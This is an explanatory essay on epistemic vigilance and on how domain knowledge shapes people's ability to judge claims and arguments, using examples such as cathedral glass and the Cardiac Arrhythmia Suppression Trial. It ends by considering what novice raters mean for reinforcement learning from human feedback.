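# Domain Knowledge and the Ability to Judge Arguments

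## Checking the speaker and checking the message

Domain knowledge is what a person correctly believes about a subject, including which inferences are safe to make in it. People use it to decide whether to believe what they hear or read, and whether an argument holds up. Psychologists and philosophers study these decisions under the name of epistemic vigilance. The topic now also matters in practice, because AI developers train their systems on the judgments of people who may know little about the questions those systems answer.

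Suppose a pharmacist's neighbour has a cold and tells her he plans to get antibiotics, because he took them last winter and was well within the week. She doesn't believe they will help, because viruses cause colds, antibiotics act on bacteria, and most colds clear up in about a week anyway. He then tells her that the windows in old cathedrals are thicker at the bottom because glass is a very slow liquid and has sagged over the centuries. She finds this interesting and repeats it at dinner. This explanation is also false. Glass at room temperature does not flow noticeably even over a thousand years. Medieval glassmakers made panes of uneven thickness, and glaziers often set the thicker edge at the bottom. The neighbour was equally sincere both times, and both times he supported a wrong explanation with a real observation, but the pharmacist caught only the first error because she knew more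 about colds than about glass.

### Why listeners need vigilance at all

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against false information from other people. They reasoned that a listener gains from learning something true and relevant, while a speaker gains when the listener thinks or does what he wanted, which a falsehood sometimes achieves better than the truth. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper, gave an evolutionary version of the argument in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, and credited it to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. If listening did people more harm than good on average, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. People listen to each other far more than any other ape does, so they must have some way of sorting what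 they hear.

People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without fear of collision, but only because everyone pays some attention to where others are going, and more when someone moves erratically.

Not everyone accepts that people are always checking. In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement first and reject it only later, if at all. *Belief*, a paper defending this "Spinozan" view, adds that people often believe a claim without considering how plausible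 it was beforehand or who it came from. Sperber and colleagues reply that the Hopi statements were of no use to the participants. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov later used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. That seems a good reply to the general claim that people are credulous by default. But Gilbert's participants also knew nothing about Hopi, so they had no beliefs that could conflict with what they read. In that respect they resemble the pharmacist listening to the story about glass.

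### Source vigilance

Source vigilance means judging a message by who sends it. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has the information, and willing to share it honestly. Either can vary with the topic and the occasion. In their example, Joan can generally be trusted on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

Calibrating trust this finely takes effort, and people often settle for cruder judgements. In a study that Sperber and colleagues cite, Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces, some for a tenth of a second and some for as long as they liked, and asked them to rate trustworthiness and other traits. The quick and slow ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness, a trait that a photograph can actually show. People therefore form these impressions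 at once and largely keep them, whether or not they are accurate. Detecting lies from demeanour is harder than most people suppose, and trained observers do badly at it even when the liars are three years old.

A track record is much better evidence. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019), 151 Americans judged which of two squiggly lines was longer in each of ten pairs, half of them chosen because they mislead most people. After each answer, the participants saw answers attributed to one or more earlier participants, which the experimenters had invented, and then learned who was right. On the tenth pair, 71% began with the wrong answer. About three quarters of those switched after seeing the answers of predecessors whose judgments had been checked on the nine earlier pairs, even though they still did not know why the other line was longer.

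The result depends on conditions that are hard to find outside the laboratory. The participants had seen the correct answer nine times before the test that counted, so they could check the source against the facts. When a later group only read a description of the expert's competence, deference dropped significantly. On most subjects, people have only a description, such as a title, a diploma or a reputation. Sperber and colleagues note that institutions help, since doctors and accountants have had to satisfy people more qualified than themselves. But they also observe that reputations often spread among people who could not assess them directly, simply because they have already spread.

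### Content vigilance

Content vigilance means judging a message by what it says, whoever sends it. In a few cases, the content alone is enough to decide whether to believe the message. A valid logical proof deserves belief even if it comes from a crook, and so does a person who says in French that he can say a few words in French. Nobody should believe a person who says aloud "I am mute". For nearly all other messages, Sperber and colleagues argue, the listener has to judge the claim against her background beliefs, meaning what she already holds true and can bring to bear on it. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the new claim may be a good reason to correct them.

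Mercier later gave the checks on source and content together the name *open vigilance*. He told 80,000 Hours that it is the same idea as epistemic vigilance, "just kind of rebranding", but the new name emphasizes that the checks mainly serve to let people accept more. Chimpanzees, he says, will generally ignore a human who points to where something is, whereas humans can accept vast amounts of information from one another because they can reject some of it. In the *Introduction* to his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he describes two checks on content.

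One is the plausibility check, which compares a claim with the listener's relevant beliefs. Sperber and colleagues call it coherence checking. The worse the fit, the more likely she is to reject the claim, as in the pharmacist's reaction to the antibiotics. The next section covers how the comparison works and what happens when there is a conflict.

Besides checking whether a message is plausible, listeners can also evaluate the argument for it by judging whether the speaker's reasons support the conclusion. Argument evaluation matters most when the message seems implausible, because people who accepted only what fitted their beliefs could never learn that they were wrong. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) identifies two reasons a listener may accept a message that clashes with her beliefs: she trusts the source, or she finds the argument good. An argument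 can show her that a conclusion she had thought implausible follows from things she already believes. This requires less trust in the speaker than deference does, since she can follow the steps herself.

### The hopeful conclusion

If listeners can evaluate arguments, good arguments should persuade them more than bad ones, and the truth should have an advantage wherever people can hear both sides. Mercier and his co-authors have drawn roughly this conclusion, with supporting evidence. It fits their wider theory of why people reason. *Why do humans reason?*, by Mercier and Sperber, proposes that the main function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments, not to improve one's private beliefs. People are biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, since they look for reasons on their own side and stop at the first few they find. They are considerably more objective when they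 evaluate other people's arguments. Mercier therefore writes in a review of reasoning research that the more a discussion contains real disagreement, the more evaluation prevails over production and the better the outcome.

The best support comes from groups working on problems with a demonstrable answer. When the members want to solve such a problem together, one person who has the right answer can nearly always convince the rest. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", and Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, count dozens of experiments that confirm their prediction. They also describe an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to change how good people thought the arguments were. Mercier's favourite example is Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematics could not be given the simple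 logical foundations that Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others had spent years looking for. After the proof, they gave up the project. Mercier probably makes this sound quicker than it was, but the proof did convince people who had strong motives to resist it.

One objection concerns a puzzle about a man who buys a horse, sells it at a profit, buys it back for more than he sold it for, and sells it at a profit again. Asked how much he has made, many people wrongly subtract a "loss" for the buy-back. Macchi and Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake stuck to it when they saw the correct calculation, and changed their minds only when the explanation dealt with the source of the error. Mercier and Sperber answer that the experiment included no group discussion, and that these people's own calculations already contained the correct one, so seeing it again told them nothing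 new. Both points are fair, but they narrow the claim. A sound argument may do little until it addresses the listener's particular mistake, and people can say what is bothering them in a conversation but not to a finished text.

### What the conclusion depends on

Mercier and Sperber write that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel is just as convincing "to a competent audience" as one from a paragon of honesty. Russell and Hilbert were about as competent an audience as Gödel could have had. The participants in the group experiments were competent too, because the puzzles contained everything they needed to solve them. Mercier and colleagues note that in the experiments where good arguments spread an unintuitive answer from person to person, everyone already agreed on the premises, so nobody had to take anything on trust. Nearly all beliefs of practical importance do require some trust, they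 add, for instance that the scientists who ran a vaccine trial did not fake their data.

Mercier makes a related concession in the introduction to *Not Born Yesterday*. He thinks that people today err mostly by rejecting good information, such as the fact that vaccines work, and he traces the main exceptions to "issues with the material" that open vigilance draws on. Someone with no other evidence will believe that the earth is flat because it looks flat, even though her checks are working as they should.

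Domain knowledge supplies that material. An expert is a person who has this knowledge for the question at hand, and a novice is a person who lacks it, however able or educated. Expertise comes in degrees, and it depends on the question: the pharmacist is an expert on antibiotics but a novice on glass. A certificate is evidence of expertise that other people can use for source vigilance, but it does not make someone an expert in this sense.

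The hopeful conclusion can be measured as a truth advantage, the extent to which judges accept or prefer true claims over false ones when both are argued for. Suppose a hundred people hear a case for the right answer and a case for a wrong one. If eighty choose the right answer, the truth advantage is large. If fifty do, there is none, and if fewer than fifty do, the false answer has the advantage. "Truth wins" means that the truth advantage is very large when the judges share the premises. How far it shrinks for novices is an empirical question that the theory of open vigilance does not settle.

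### Raters

The size of the truth advantage among raters fairly directly determines how strongly a common method of training AI systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback, favors true answers. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces two answers to the same question, and a rater (a person whose judgments developers use to evaluate or train the system) marks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The procedure does not include checking whether an answer is true. If 80% of raters prefer the true answer to a false one, the true answer should score about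 1.4 higher, and training pushes toward it. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If only 40% prefer the true answer, the gap is about −0.4, and training pushes toward the false one.

Raters also have less to work with than the pharmacist had. Both answers usually come from the same AI system, so source vigilance doesn't help the rater choose between them. That leaves the plausibility check and argument evaluation, both of which need knowledge of the subject. Raters also usually have to pick one of the two answers, whereas people in ordinary life can leave a claim alone. Mercier agreed with his interviewer at 80,000 Hours that this is people's default when a claim conflicts with their beliefs, comes from a source they don't trust, and is backed by an argument they don't feel qualified to judge.

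## How a claim is checked against what the listener believes

The pharmacist was only trying to understand her neighbour's claim about antibiotics, but from the beliefs she used to understand it, she could also see that it was wrong. Sperber and colleagues think the plausibility check usually works this way. It adds little work to comprehension because both draw on the same few beliefs. That would explain how people can check most of what they hear without noticing any effort, and why they miss so much when they know little about the subject.

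### From understanding a claim to noticing a conflict

A listener can't compare a new claim with everything she believes, and even picking out a few relevant beliefs to test each remark would take a lot of effort over a day. Sperber and colleagues argue that she doesn't need to, because she already has to bring background beliefs to mind to work out what a speaker means. The idea comes from relevance theory, Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication, which holds that beliefs related to a remark come to mind automatically and that the listener combines them with the remark to find an interpretation that makes the remark worth her attention. The pharmacist, for example, thinks of colds and what antibiotics do just to understand her neighbour's point.

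Some experimental evidence supports this step. *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) describes a study by Singer in which participants read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. They then answered the question "Does water extinguish fire?" faster than they did after control sentences that described one event following another. The sentences about Dorothy don't mention that water puts out fires, so the readers seem to have supplied that belief themselves while trying to make sense of the story.

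A listener who combines a remark with what she already believes may reach a new conclusion that follows from neither alone, become more or less sure of an existing belief, or find a contradiction. When her own senses contradict a belief, she updates it. If she thinks Joan is in the garden and then hears her talking in the living room, she now believes that Joan is in the living room. When another person contradicts a belief, that person may be wrong, so her response depends on how much she trusts the speaker and how sure she is of the belief. If a drunk in the street tells her there is a white elephant around the corner, she dismisses it. If she had guessed from Gil's looks that he was in his early twenties, and Gil tells her he is 29, she corrects her guess. It is harder to know what to believe when she trusts the speaker and is also sure of her belief. Suppose instead that she is confident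 in her estimate of Gil's age, and Lucy, whom she trusts, tells her that he must be in his early thirties. She then has to give up either her estimate or some of her trust in Lucy.

Two claims can also conflict because of a third belief. Suppose the listener thinks Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says he is 22. These claims conflict only because the listener also believes that medical training takes many years, so almost nobody is a doctor at 22. She is very sure of this, so she must doubt either Lucy or the idea that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that removes the conflict. Often one change is so much easier that the listener never notices the others. Otherwise she typically has to decide consciously, by thinking about her own beliefs and where she got them.

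### When no conflict appears

A listener who doesn't know how long medical training takes can hear that Gil is 22 and that he is a doctor, and find nothing odd about it. This is because she has no belief that would make the combination implausible, not because she has considered it and judged it plausible. The pharmacist was in the same position with the cathedral windows.

When a listener notices no conflict between a claim and what she believes, the claim may fit what she knows, or she may know nothing to compare it with. She may not be able to tell which, because in both cases she understands the claim and the conversation moves on. How much she can conclude depends on how often she would have noticed a falsehood. Suppose an expert notices a conflict with 90% of the false claims in her field, and mistakenly with 5% of the true ones. If she thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false,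 and then notices nothing wrong with it, she can be about 90% sure that it is true. If a novice notices a conflict with 5% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, the odds are still even after she notices nothing wrong, so she would be mistaken to feel as reassured as the expert.

Abendroth and Richter (2021) write that readers are usually unaware that they can't fully understand and evaluate complex scientific debates, especially when a text makes the science look easy. Such readers often judge the information by whether it fits what they already believe, without examining it critically.

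Partial knowledge can make a false claim easier to believe. The pharmacist knew that liquids sink and that old panes are often thicker at the bottom, and the story about glass fitted both. Richter and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to accept a claim when they can picture the situation in a way that agrees with what they already know. They cite experiments by Klaus Fiedler and colleagues in which questions or assertions about a person's behaviour later shifted participants' ratings of that behaviour, even if the participants had explicitly rejected what they read. This happened only when the content matched what participants already knew.

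People rely more on the source when they can't judge a claim by its content. *When does source information help?* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants rated statements as true or false and were more likely to accept those attributed to competent sources. The effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for true or false ones. The source can also matter when readers find a claim implausible. In two experiments with short stories, *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* finds support for Sperber and colleagues' view that a listener weighs a claim's conflict with her beliefs against her trust in the speaker.

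Distrust may even change which beliefs come to mind. In another study that Richter and colleagues describe, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein taught participants to associate round-eyed and narrow-eyed faces with true or false messages. They then showed a face and a word, and asked whether the next word was an adjective or a noun. When participants had learned to distrust the face, a word such as "hollow" helped them respond to its opposite, "full", more than "transient" helped them respond to its synonym, "temporary". Only a tenth of a second separated the two words, too little time for deliberate thought, which suggests that suspicious people automatically think of the contrary of what they read. But they can do this only if they know what the contrary is, and few people know what it would be for a claim about medieval glass.

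### Testing the check with familiar and unfamiliar facts

On Gilbert's view, knowledge can help a person "unbelieve" a falsehood only after she has accepted it, and only if she has attention to spare. Besides the experiment with Hopi words, he and his colleagues in 1990 taught participants invented facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Participants who had to speed-read false statements about the animal tended to judge them true later. In experiments from 1993, participants read fictitious crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some details as false. Those who read under time pressure or while doing a distracting task later took some false details for true, and the prison terms they recommended shifted in line with those details.

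Richter and colleagues pointed out that none of these participants could have had any beliefs about the material. To supply the missing comparison, they had 12 psychology students judge 288 short statements as true or false and rate how sure they were. They then selected statements that the students had judged confidently and almost unanimously, such as "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible", and statements on which the students had been unsure and evenly split, such as "Krypton is a noble gas".

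In the main experiment, 36 other students studied 96 of these statements. After each one, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Half the time, a tone sounded while the word was showing and the students had to press a key, which drew their attention away from the word. Later they answered questions such as "Does perfume contain scents?" with a deadline of 1.4 to 2.4 seconds. Late answers counted as wrong, so scores below 50% are not necessarily worse than guessing.

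The distracting tone reduced correct answers about unfamiliar false statements from 55% to 45%, replicating Gilbert's result with real facts. For familiar false statements, 83% of answers were correct without the tone and 79% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tone made no difference to answers about true statements, whether familiar or unfamiliar. The experiment had so few participants that it can't rule out a small effect of distraction when people know the subject, and the interaction with background beliefs was only just significant.

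A defender of Gilbert could reply that the students briefly believed that soft soap is edible, then corrected themselves when they reached the question. Richter and colleagues varied the deadline partly to test this. If the students corrected themselves at that point, a shorter deadline should have greatly reduced their accuracy even on familiar statements. The shortest deadline did reduce their accuracy on familiar statements they had studied, but less steeply than on familiar statements they had not studied or on unfamiliar ones.

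A second experiment, with 38 students, used only familiar statements and never told the students which were true. Afterwards they correctly judged 82% of the statements they had studied, with or without the distracting tone, and 73% of new ones. They got about 79% of the false statements right if they had read them before and 65% if they hadn't. This is evidence against the idea that understanding a falsehood means believing it, since an earlier reading would then make students worse at rejecting it. Part of the gain, though, may come from reading a familiar sentence faster. Half the students were told to remember whether the statements were true and half only to remember the statements, and the two groups did equally well. But the researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the instruction on how people handled false statements,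 so this is limited evidence that the instruction made no difference.

### Whether people can switch the check off

The better evidence that the check is unintentional comes from a task in which it only gets in the way. Richter and colleagues modelled the task on the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in green. They showed 32 students three-word sentences, one word at a time, and asked whether the last word was spelled correctly. Whether the sentence was true had no bearing on the answer. The students took an average of 893 milliseconds to say "yes" to a correctly spelled word that ended a false sentence, and 744 milliseconds if the sentence was true. For misspelled words, where the answer was "no", the gap was only 46 milliseconds. A false sentence apparently produced a tendency to answer "no", which the students had to overcome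 when the word was spelled correctly.

In a faster version with 37 students, the effect appeared in both directions. At the end of a false sentence, people were slower to say "yes" than "no" (912 against 790 milliseconds), and at the end of a true sentence they were slower to say "no" than "yes" (758 against 697). The words in the true and false sentences appeared together about equally often in large collections of text, so word association is unlikely to explain the effect. The results would fit Weil and Mudrik's (2019) suggestion that people detect a falsehood by noticing a mismatch between the parts of the sentence, without first calling up the true statement. For example, a reader could notice that soap and eating don't belong together without having any particular correct sentence in mind.

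In *Can readers ignore implausibility?*, Isberner and Richter tested whether the effect extends from plainly false statements to events that are merely unlikely. Their 70 participants read pairs of sentences such as "Frank has a broken pipe. He calls the plumber." In the implausible version, Frank had a broken leg. Participants took 1,103 milliseconds to confirm that a word like "plumber" was spelled correctly when it was implausible, and 990 when it was plausible. When the word was misspelled, the difference was only 34 milliseconds. To check that readers weren't just reacting to an unexpected word, the researchers also ended some stories with a plausible but hard-to-predict word, such as "tradesman". The effect didn't depend on how predictable the word was.

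In a follow-up, 67 participants only had to say whether the last word had changed colour. They were 31 milliseconds slower to say "yes" when the word was implausible, but implausibility made no real difference to "no" answers. This interaction was significant when the researchers analysed the results by participant and in a model that combined participants and sentences, but not by sentence alone. The effect is small and less certain than the one in the spelling task. One likely reason is that people can judge colour while hardly taking in what the words mean.

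Implausible words never made it easier to say "no". Isberner and Richter take this as a sign that implausibility makes people less ready to accept a claim but doesn't make them reject it. A man with a broken leg, for example, might have some reason to call a plumber. This agrees with Sperber and colleagues' view that a conflict between a claim and the listener's beliefs only raises the question of which to give up.

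Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues, in *Validating the truth of propositions*, challenged the idea that the check is automatic. Their participants read simple true or false sentences, then responded to the word "true" or "false". They responded faster when the word matched the sentence, but only if the experimenters had put them in an evaluative frame of mind. Otherwise, there was no evidence that they had checked the sentences at all. The researchers object that judging spellings as correct or wrong, as Richter's participants did, may itself put people in this frame of mind.

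Changing the task to colour partly answers this objection. Isberner and Richter (2014), in *Does Validation During Language Comprehension Depend on an Evaluative Mindset?*, then addressed it directly and found that readers check what they read even if the task doesn't encourage it, provided that they process its meaning. Later studies listed by Wertgen, Richter and Rouet found similar slowing with other kinds of linguistic and audiovisual material. It is still uncertain whether people check what they read when they have no particular purpose. This matters less for raters of AI answers, because their job is to evaluate, and both camps find that people check what they read when they are evaluating it.

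A larger limitation is that Richter and colleagues used unfamiliar statements only as filler in the spelling experiments. These experiments therefore show that people check statements when they know the subject, but the comparison with people who don't know it comes mainly from the memory experiment with 36 students.

### How far the two sides can be reconciled

Richter and colleagues say that their experiments clarify the scope of Gilbert's model, and they don't claim to have refuted it. In their view, the model works when people have little or no strong background knowledge to bring to a message. They also explain why such knowledge should matter.

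What a reader remembers after rejecting a statement depends on whether she knows what is true instead. Someone who reads that fire trucks are green can picture a red one, and later she remembers the red one. Someone who reads that apple trees bloom in December may be sure that this is wrong without knowing exactly when they do bloom, so she forms a vaguer picture of a tree in flower some time in spring or early summer. Someone who learns only that "A Monishna is a star" is false has nothing to put in its place, so she has to remember the sentence itself together with a mental note that it is false. If she is distracted, she may remember the sentence but forget that it is false.

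This also accounts for experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov in which participants learned facts about a fictitious person. Distraction did little harm when they learned that "This person is a liberal" was false, since they could infer what he was instead. It caused errors with "This person walks barefoot to work", because learning that this is false leaves open how the person does get to work. Similarly, if a patient who knows nothing about how aspirin affects teeth reads in a leaflet that it is false that aspirin destroys tooth enamel, she may later remember having read that it does.

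People can overlook a conflict between a claim and something they know if that knowledge isn't prominent in memory at that moment. According to Richter and colleagues, people are more likely to notice a conflict when the belief comes to mind easily, is connected to other beliefs that the message can call up, is held with reasonable certainty, and bears on whether the new claim is true.

*Comprehension and Validation of Text Information*, by Richter and Rapp, summarises three experiments in which Cook and O'Brien found that checking depends on how strongly the information in a story is associated with the reader's knowledge of the world. Cook and O'Brien proposed a model in which related memories become active, the reader links them to the text, and she then checks the result. Richter, Münchow and Abendroth (2019) report that a growing number of researchers now treat this checking as a third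 basic part of comprehension, alongside activation and integration.

Singer and Doering, as summarized by Richter and Rapp, compared people who were better and worse at retrieving knowledge while reading. The better retrievers had difficulty with false sentences, with or without a negation, which suggests that they noticed the mismatch even before processing the "not". The others had difficulty with false affirmative sentences and true negated ones, as people do when they verify sentences deliberately.

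Researchers still dispute whether people assess a statement only after they have understood it. Sperber and colleagues think the two may happen at the same time, so that people work out what a speaker means on the assumption that he can be trusted while also working out whether he can. Richter and colleagues favour a similar view but acknowledge that their own data provide no evidence about the order. A person with the relevant knowledge might accept a falsehood for a fraction of a second, then reject it too quickly for any of these tasks to detect. This would matter to a theory of belief but make little practical difference, since an expert would soon reject the falsehood and a novice would be left with it either way.

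In most of these experiments the readers' beliefs were correct, because the claims were about familiar things such as soap and perfume. On public controversies that involve science, people's beliefs can be wrong. In *More than true or false*, participants judged whether claims on such issues were valid, and they took longer over true claims that contradicted their beliefs. The paper suggests that they were checking the claims against those beliefs. Since the participants knew they were judging validity, this doesn't show that the slowing is involuntary. It does show why background beliefs are not the same as domain knowledge, since a reader who is convinced of something false can find a true claim implausible and may notice no conflict when a false claim agrees with her.

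## How an argument is checked, and which parts need knowledge of the field

A listener can evaluate the argument for a claim that conflicts with her beliefs. She can check some of the things she needs to without knowing the subject, but usually not the ones that determine whether the argument is good.

### Claim, data and warrant

Much of the research on how people evaluate arguments starts from an analysis that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. The claim is the statement someone argues for, and the data are the facts he offers in support. The warrant is the rule by which facts of this kind support a claim of this kind, and speakers usually leave it unstated. For example, a man might claim that antibiotics will cure his cold, and offer as data that he took them last winter and was well within a week. His argument works only with a warrant such as "if someone gets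 better after taking a medicine, the medicine made him better". Once someone states this warrant, anyone who knows that colds pass by themselves can see what is wrong with it.

Von der Mühlen (2018), in *Fostering Students' Epistemic Competences when Dealing with Scientific Literature*, uses arguments about nuclear power to show how an argument can fail. "Nuclear power plants should be abolished, because nuclear power plants should be abolished" is valid in formal logic but gives no reason to agree. "Because they produce energy" is a reason, but it doesn't support the claim. "Because their waste poses a problem for the environment" does support it, given a warrant such as "things that pollute the environment should be prohibited". Toulmin's scheme also includes backing, which is evidence for the warrant (such as why the waste is dangerous), and rebuttals, such as the point that nuclear plants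 emit less carbon dioxide than fossil fuels do. Scientists are supposed to state their warrants in their papers, but readers of everyday arguments and popular science often have to infer them.

### Three judgments about an argument

Shaw (1996), in *The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning*, studied what people consider when they judge arguments. As von der Mühlen describes it, she proposed that they can check whether the statements are true, whether the data bear on the claim, and whether the speaker has left out something relevant, such as another explanation of the same facts. The neighbour's statements are true, since he did take antibiotics and did get better. His argument fails the other two checks because he would have recovered anyway.

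When Shaw gave participants newspaper and magazine editorials, they were more likely to object to the truth of the premises and conclusions than to the link between them. In a second experiment, participants were also better and faster at formulating objections to truth. They got better at objecting to the link if they first identified the premises and the conclusion, or rated how well the premises supported the conclusion.

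This may be because the plausibility check can catch a false statement, but when the weak point is an unwritten warrant, nothing on the page contradicts the reader's beliefs. She has to work out the rule before she can doubt it. That would explain why it helps to take the argument apart, but it's less clear why rating how believable the premises and conclusions were also helped Shaw's participants object to the link.

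### What a novice can check

A reader can find some faults in an argument without knowing the field. If a report describes a drug as harmless to every patient and two pages later mentions a patient whom the drug killed, she needs no medical knowledge to see the contradiction. She can also notice when a reason only repeats the claim. Von der Mühlen gives the example of a text in which people who share opinions feel more attracted to each other because their liking for each other increases. Attraction and liking mean the same thing here, so the reason adds nothing to the claim.

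Even spotting a circular argument takes some vocabulary. "The patient has tachycardia because his heart is beating too fast" is circular because tachycardia means a fast heartbeat, but a reader who doesn't know the word may take the sentence for an ordinary explanation.

Other well-known fallacies look like faults of logic, but spotting them often takes knowledge of the subject. One of von der Mühlen's examples is the argument that exams are unnecessary because good students study with or without them and bad students never study. Everybody has met students who are neither, so everybody can see the flaw. Her other example is the claim that a psychological trait must be either inherited or acquired. To reject it, a reader has to know that a trait can be both. To judge whether an argument generalises from too few cases, a reader also has to know how much the cases vary. A chemist who has measured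 the melting point of one sample of pure copper can expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature, but a doctor who has seen one patient recover can't predict much about the next.

Von der Mühlen, following the informal logicians Blair and Johnson, counts the relevance of a reason to its claim as part of an argument's internal consistency, along with whether the reasons are sufficient. Although this suggests that a careful reader could judge relevance from the text alone, that is true only when the text states the warrant and gives some support for it, or when the warrant is common knowledge. Otherwise the reader must already know the warrant.

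General training in reasoning helps somewhat. Von der Mühlen cites a study by Lehman and Nisbett in which college students learned rules of inference in their courses. When the researchers called them at home several months later, the students applied the rules to new topics without prompting. A student who has learned such rules knows to ask how large a sample was or whether something else could have caused the effect, but she still needs to know the field to answer.

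### The heart drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, irregular beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so in the 1980s it seemed to doctors that the drugs would prevent deaths.

The claim is that the drugs will prevent deaths. The data are that the irregular beats are associated with a higher risk of death and that the drugs suppress the beats. The warrant is that removing the beats also removes the danger associated with them. The warrant had some backing, since sudden deaths of this kind usually come from a chaotic heart rhythm, which an extra beat can set off.

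The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the argument. The investigators first gave the drugs to patients with irregular beats and kept those whose irregular beats were suppressed by a drug. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. In 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

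The data were still correct, and only the warrant was wrong. People with frequent irregular beats are at higher risk, and the drugs had suppressed the beats of every patient who entered the comparison. But the beats could have been just a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would have been like suppressing the cough of someone with pneumonia. That would make the drugs useless, but it wouldn't explain why they killed people. To explain the deaths, one has to know that drugs of this type slow the electrical signals in the heart, and that in damaged muscle this can help start the fatal rhythm they were meant to prevent.

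A layperson who read the argument in 1985 would have found no contradiction or circularity in it. She could have confirmed, by asking a doctor or looking it up, that the drugs suppress irregular beats. The data would have seemed relevant to the claim, because it sounds like common sense that fewer dangerous beats mean fewer deaths. If she had taken a course in statistics, she might have wondered whether the beats caused the deaths or were only a sign of something else. But she couldn't have found out by thinking about it, and nothing in the argument would have suggested to her that a drug against irregular heartbeats can cause worse ones. The argument's mistake was to infer fewer deaths from fewer irregular beats, and she couldn't have tested that inference on her own.

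Many cardiologists accepted the warrant too, so expertise did not guarantee that someone would see the flaw in the argument. But cardiologists knew enough to see that it depended on an untested assumption and to design a trial to test it. After the trial, the layperson was much better able to judge the argument. She could understand that more people had died in one group than in the other without knowing how the heart conducts electricity. She still had to trust the investigators' figures and know why it mattered that they had assigned patients to the groups at random.

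### A novice between two experts

Experts often disagree in front of people who can't follow the details. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can ever be justified in believing one expert rather than the other. He assumed that the novice has no time to become an expert and no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to use. A patient hearing two cardiologists argue about encainide in 1985 would have been in this position.

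Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice can't tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. The novice may not understand the words, or he may understand the statement but have no way of assessing it, as with "people who have these beats often are more likely to die suddenly". An exoteric statement, such as "a manufacturer has paid one of the cardiologists", is outside the field, and the novice may be able to check it. Goldman supposes that a large part of any expert's argument is esoteric. He adds that the novice is badly placed to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion, since each expert will say her own evidence is strong and her opponent will usually deny it. In Toulmin's terms, the novice can't check most of the data or the warrant.

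Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from the debate. Suppose the first expert offers a rebuttal whenever the second offers evidence, but the second never answers the first one's evidence. The novice can't judge whether the rebuttals are correct, but he can see that only the first expert keeps answering. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He argues that a good explanation for it is that the first expert has more information or better methods, which would make her more likely to be right. The novice would be justified in leaning towards her conclusion without having followed the reasons for it.

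Goldman's novice watches an argument to learn about the speaker, much as an employer might listen to a candidate discussing a subject the employer has never studied. This is a form of source vigilance, though it uses the content of what people say. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) match Goldman's kinds of evidence with Mercier's mechanisms of open vigilance, and they pair the evidence from arguments with the plausibility check and argument evaluation. That pairing suits a novice who can follow an argument and accept its conclusion on the merits, which Goldman thinks novices can rarely do. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also object that Goldman treats all novices as competent and unbiased, when they differ in how well they can assess messages and sources.

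### Arguing well without being right

Goldman saw that his test could mislead. An expert may reply quickly and fluently because she has thought about the objections before, or because a lawyer has coached her. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide in settings such as courts, where people will pay a lot for a convincing one.

Others think this undermines the test altogether. Grundmann writes in *Experts* that a quack might perform as well in a debate as a real expert, or better. One could repair the test by counting only good objections and correct answers, but then the novice would need expertise to apply it. Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, where he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He suspects that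 disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good arguments and good replies.

The objection is strong, but neither philosopher measured how often the side that is wrong performs better, which is what matters to the novice. If experts who are right dominate a debate twice as often as experts who are wrong, a novice who starts at even odds should become 67% confident in the one who dominates. If good performances are equally common on both sides, he learns nothing from the debate. If Levy is right about prepared debaters, a good performance should sometimes make him more suspicious. The ratio presumably depends on how much time and money people have spent on sounding right. It would be high for two doctors talking informally about a patient and low for the hired witnesses in a lawsuit. A later section covers attempts to measure something similar in debates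 between AI systems.

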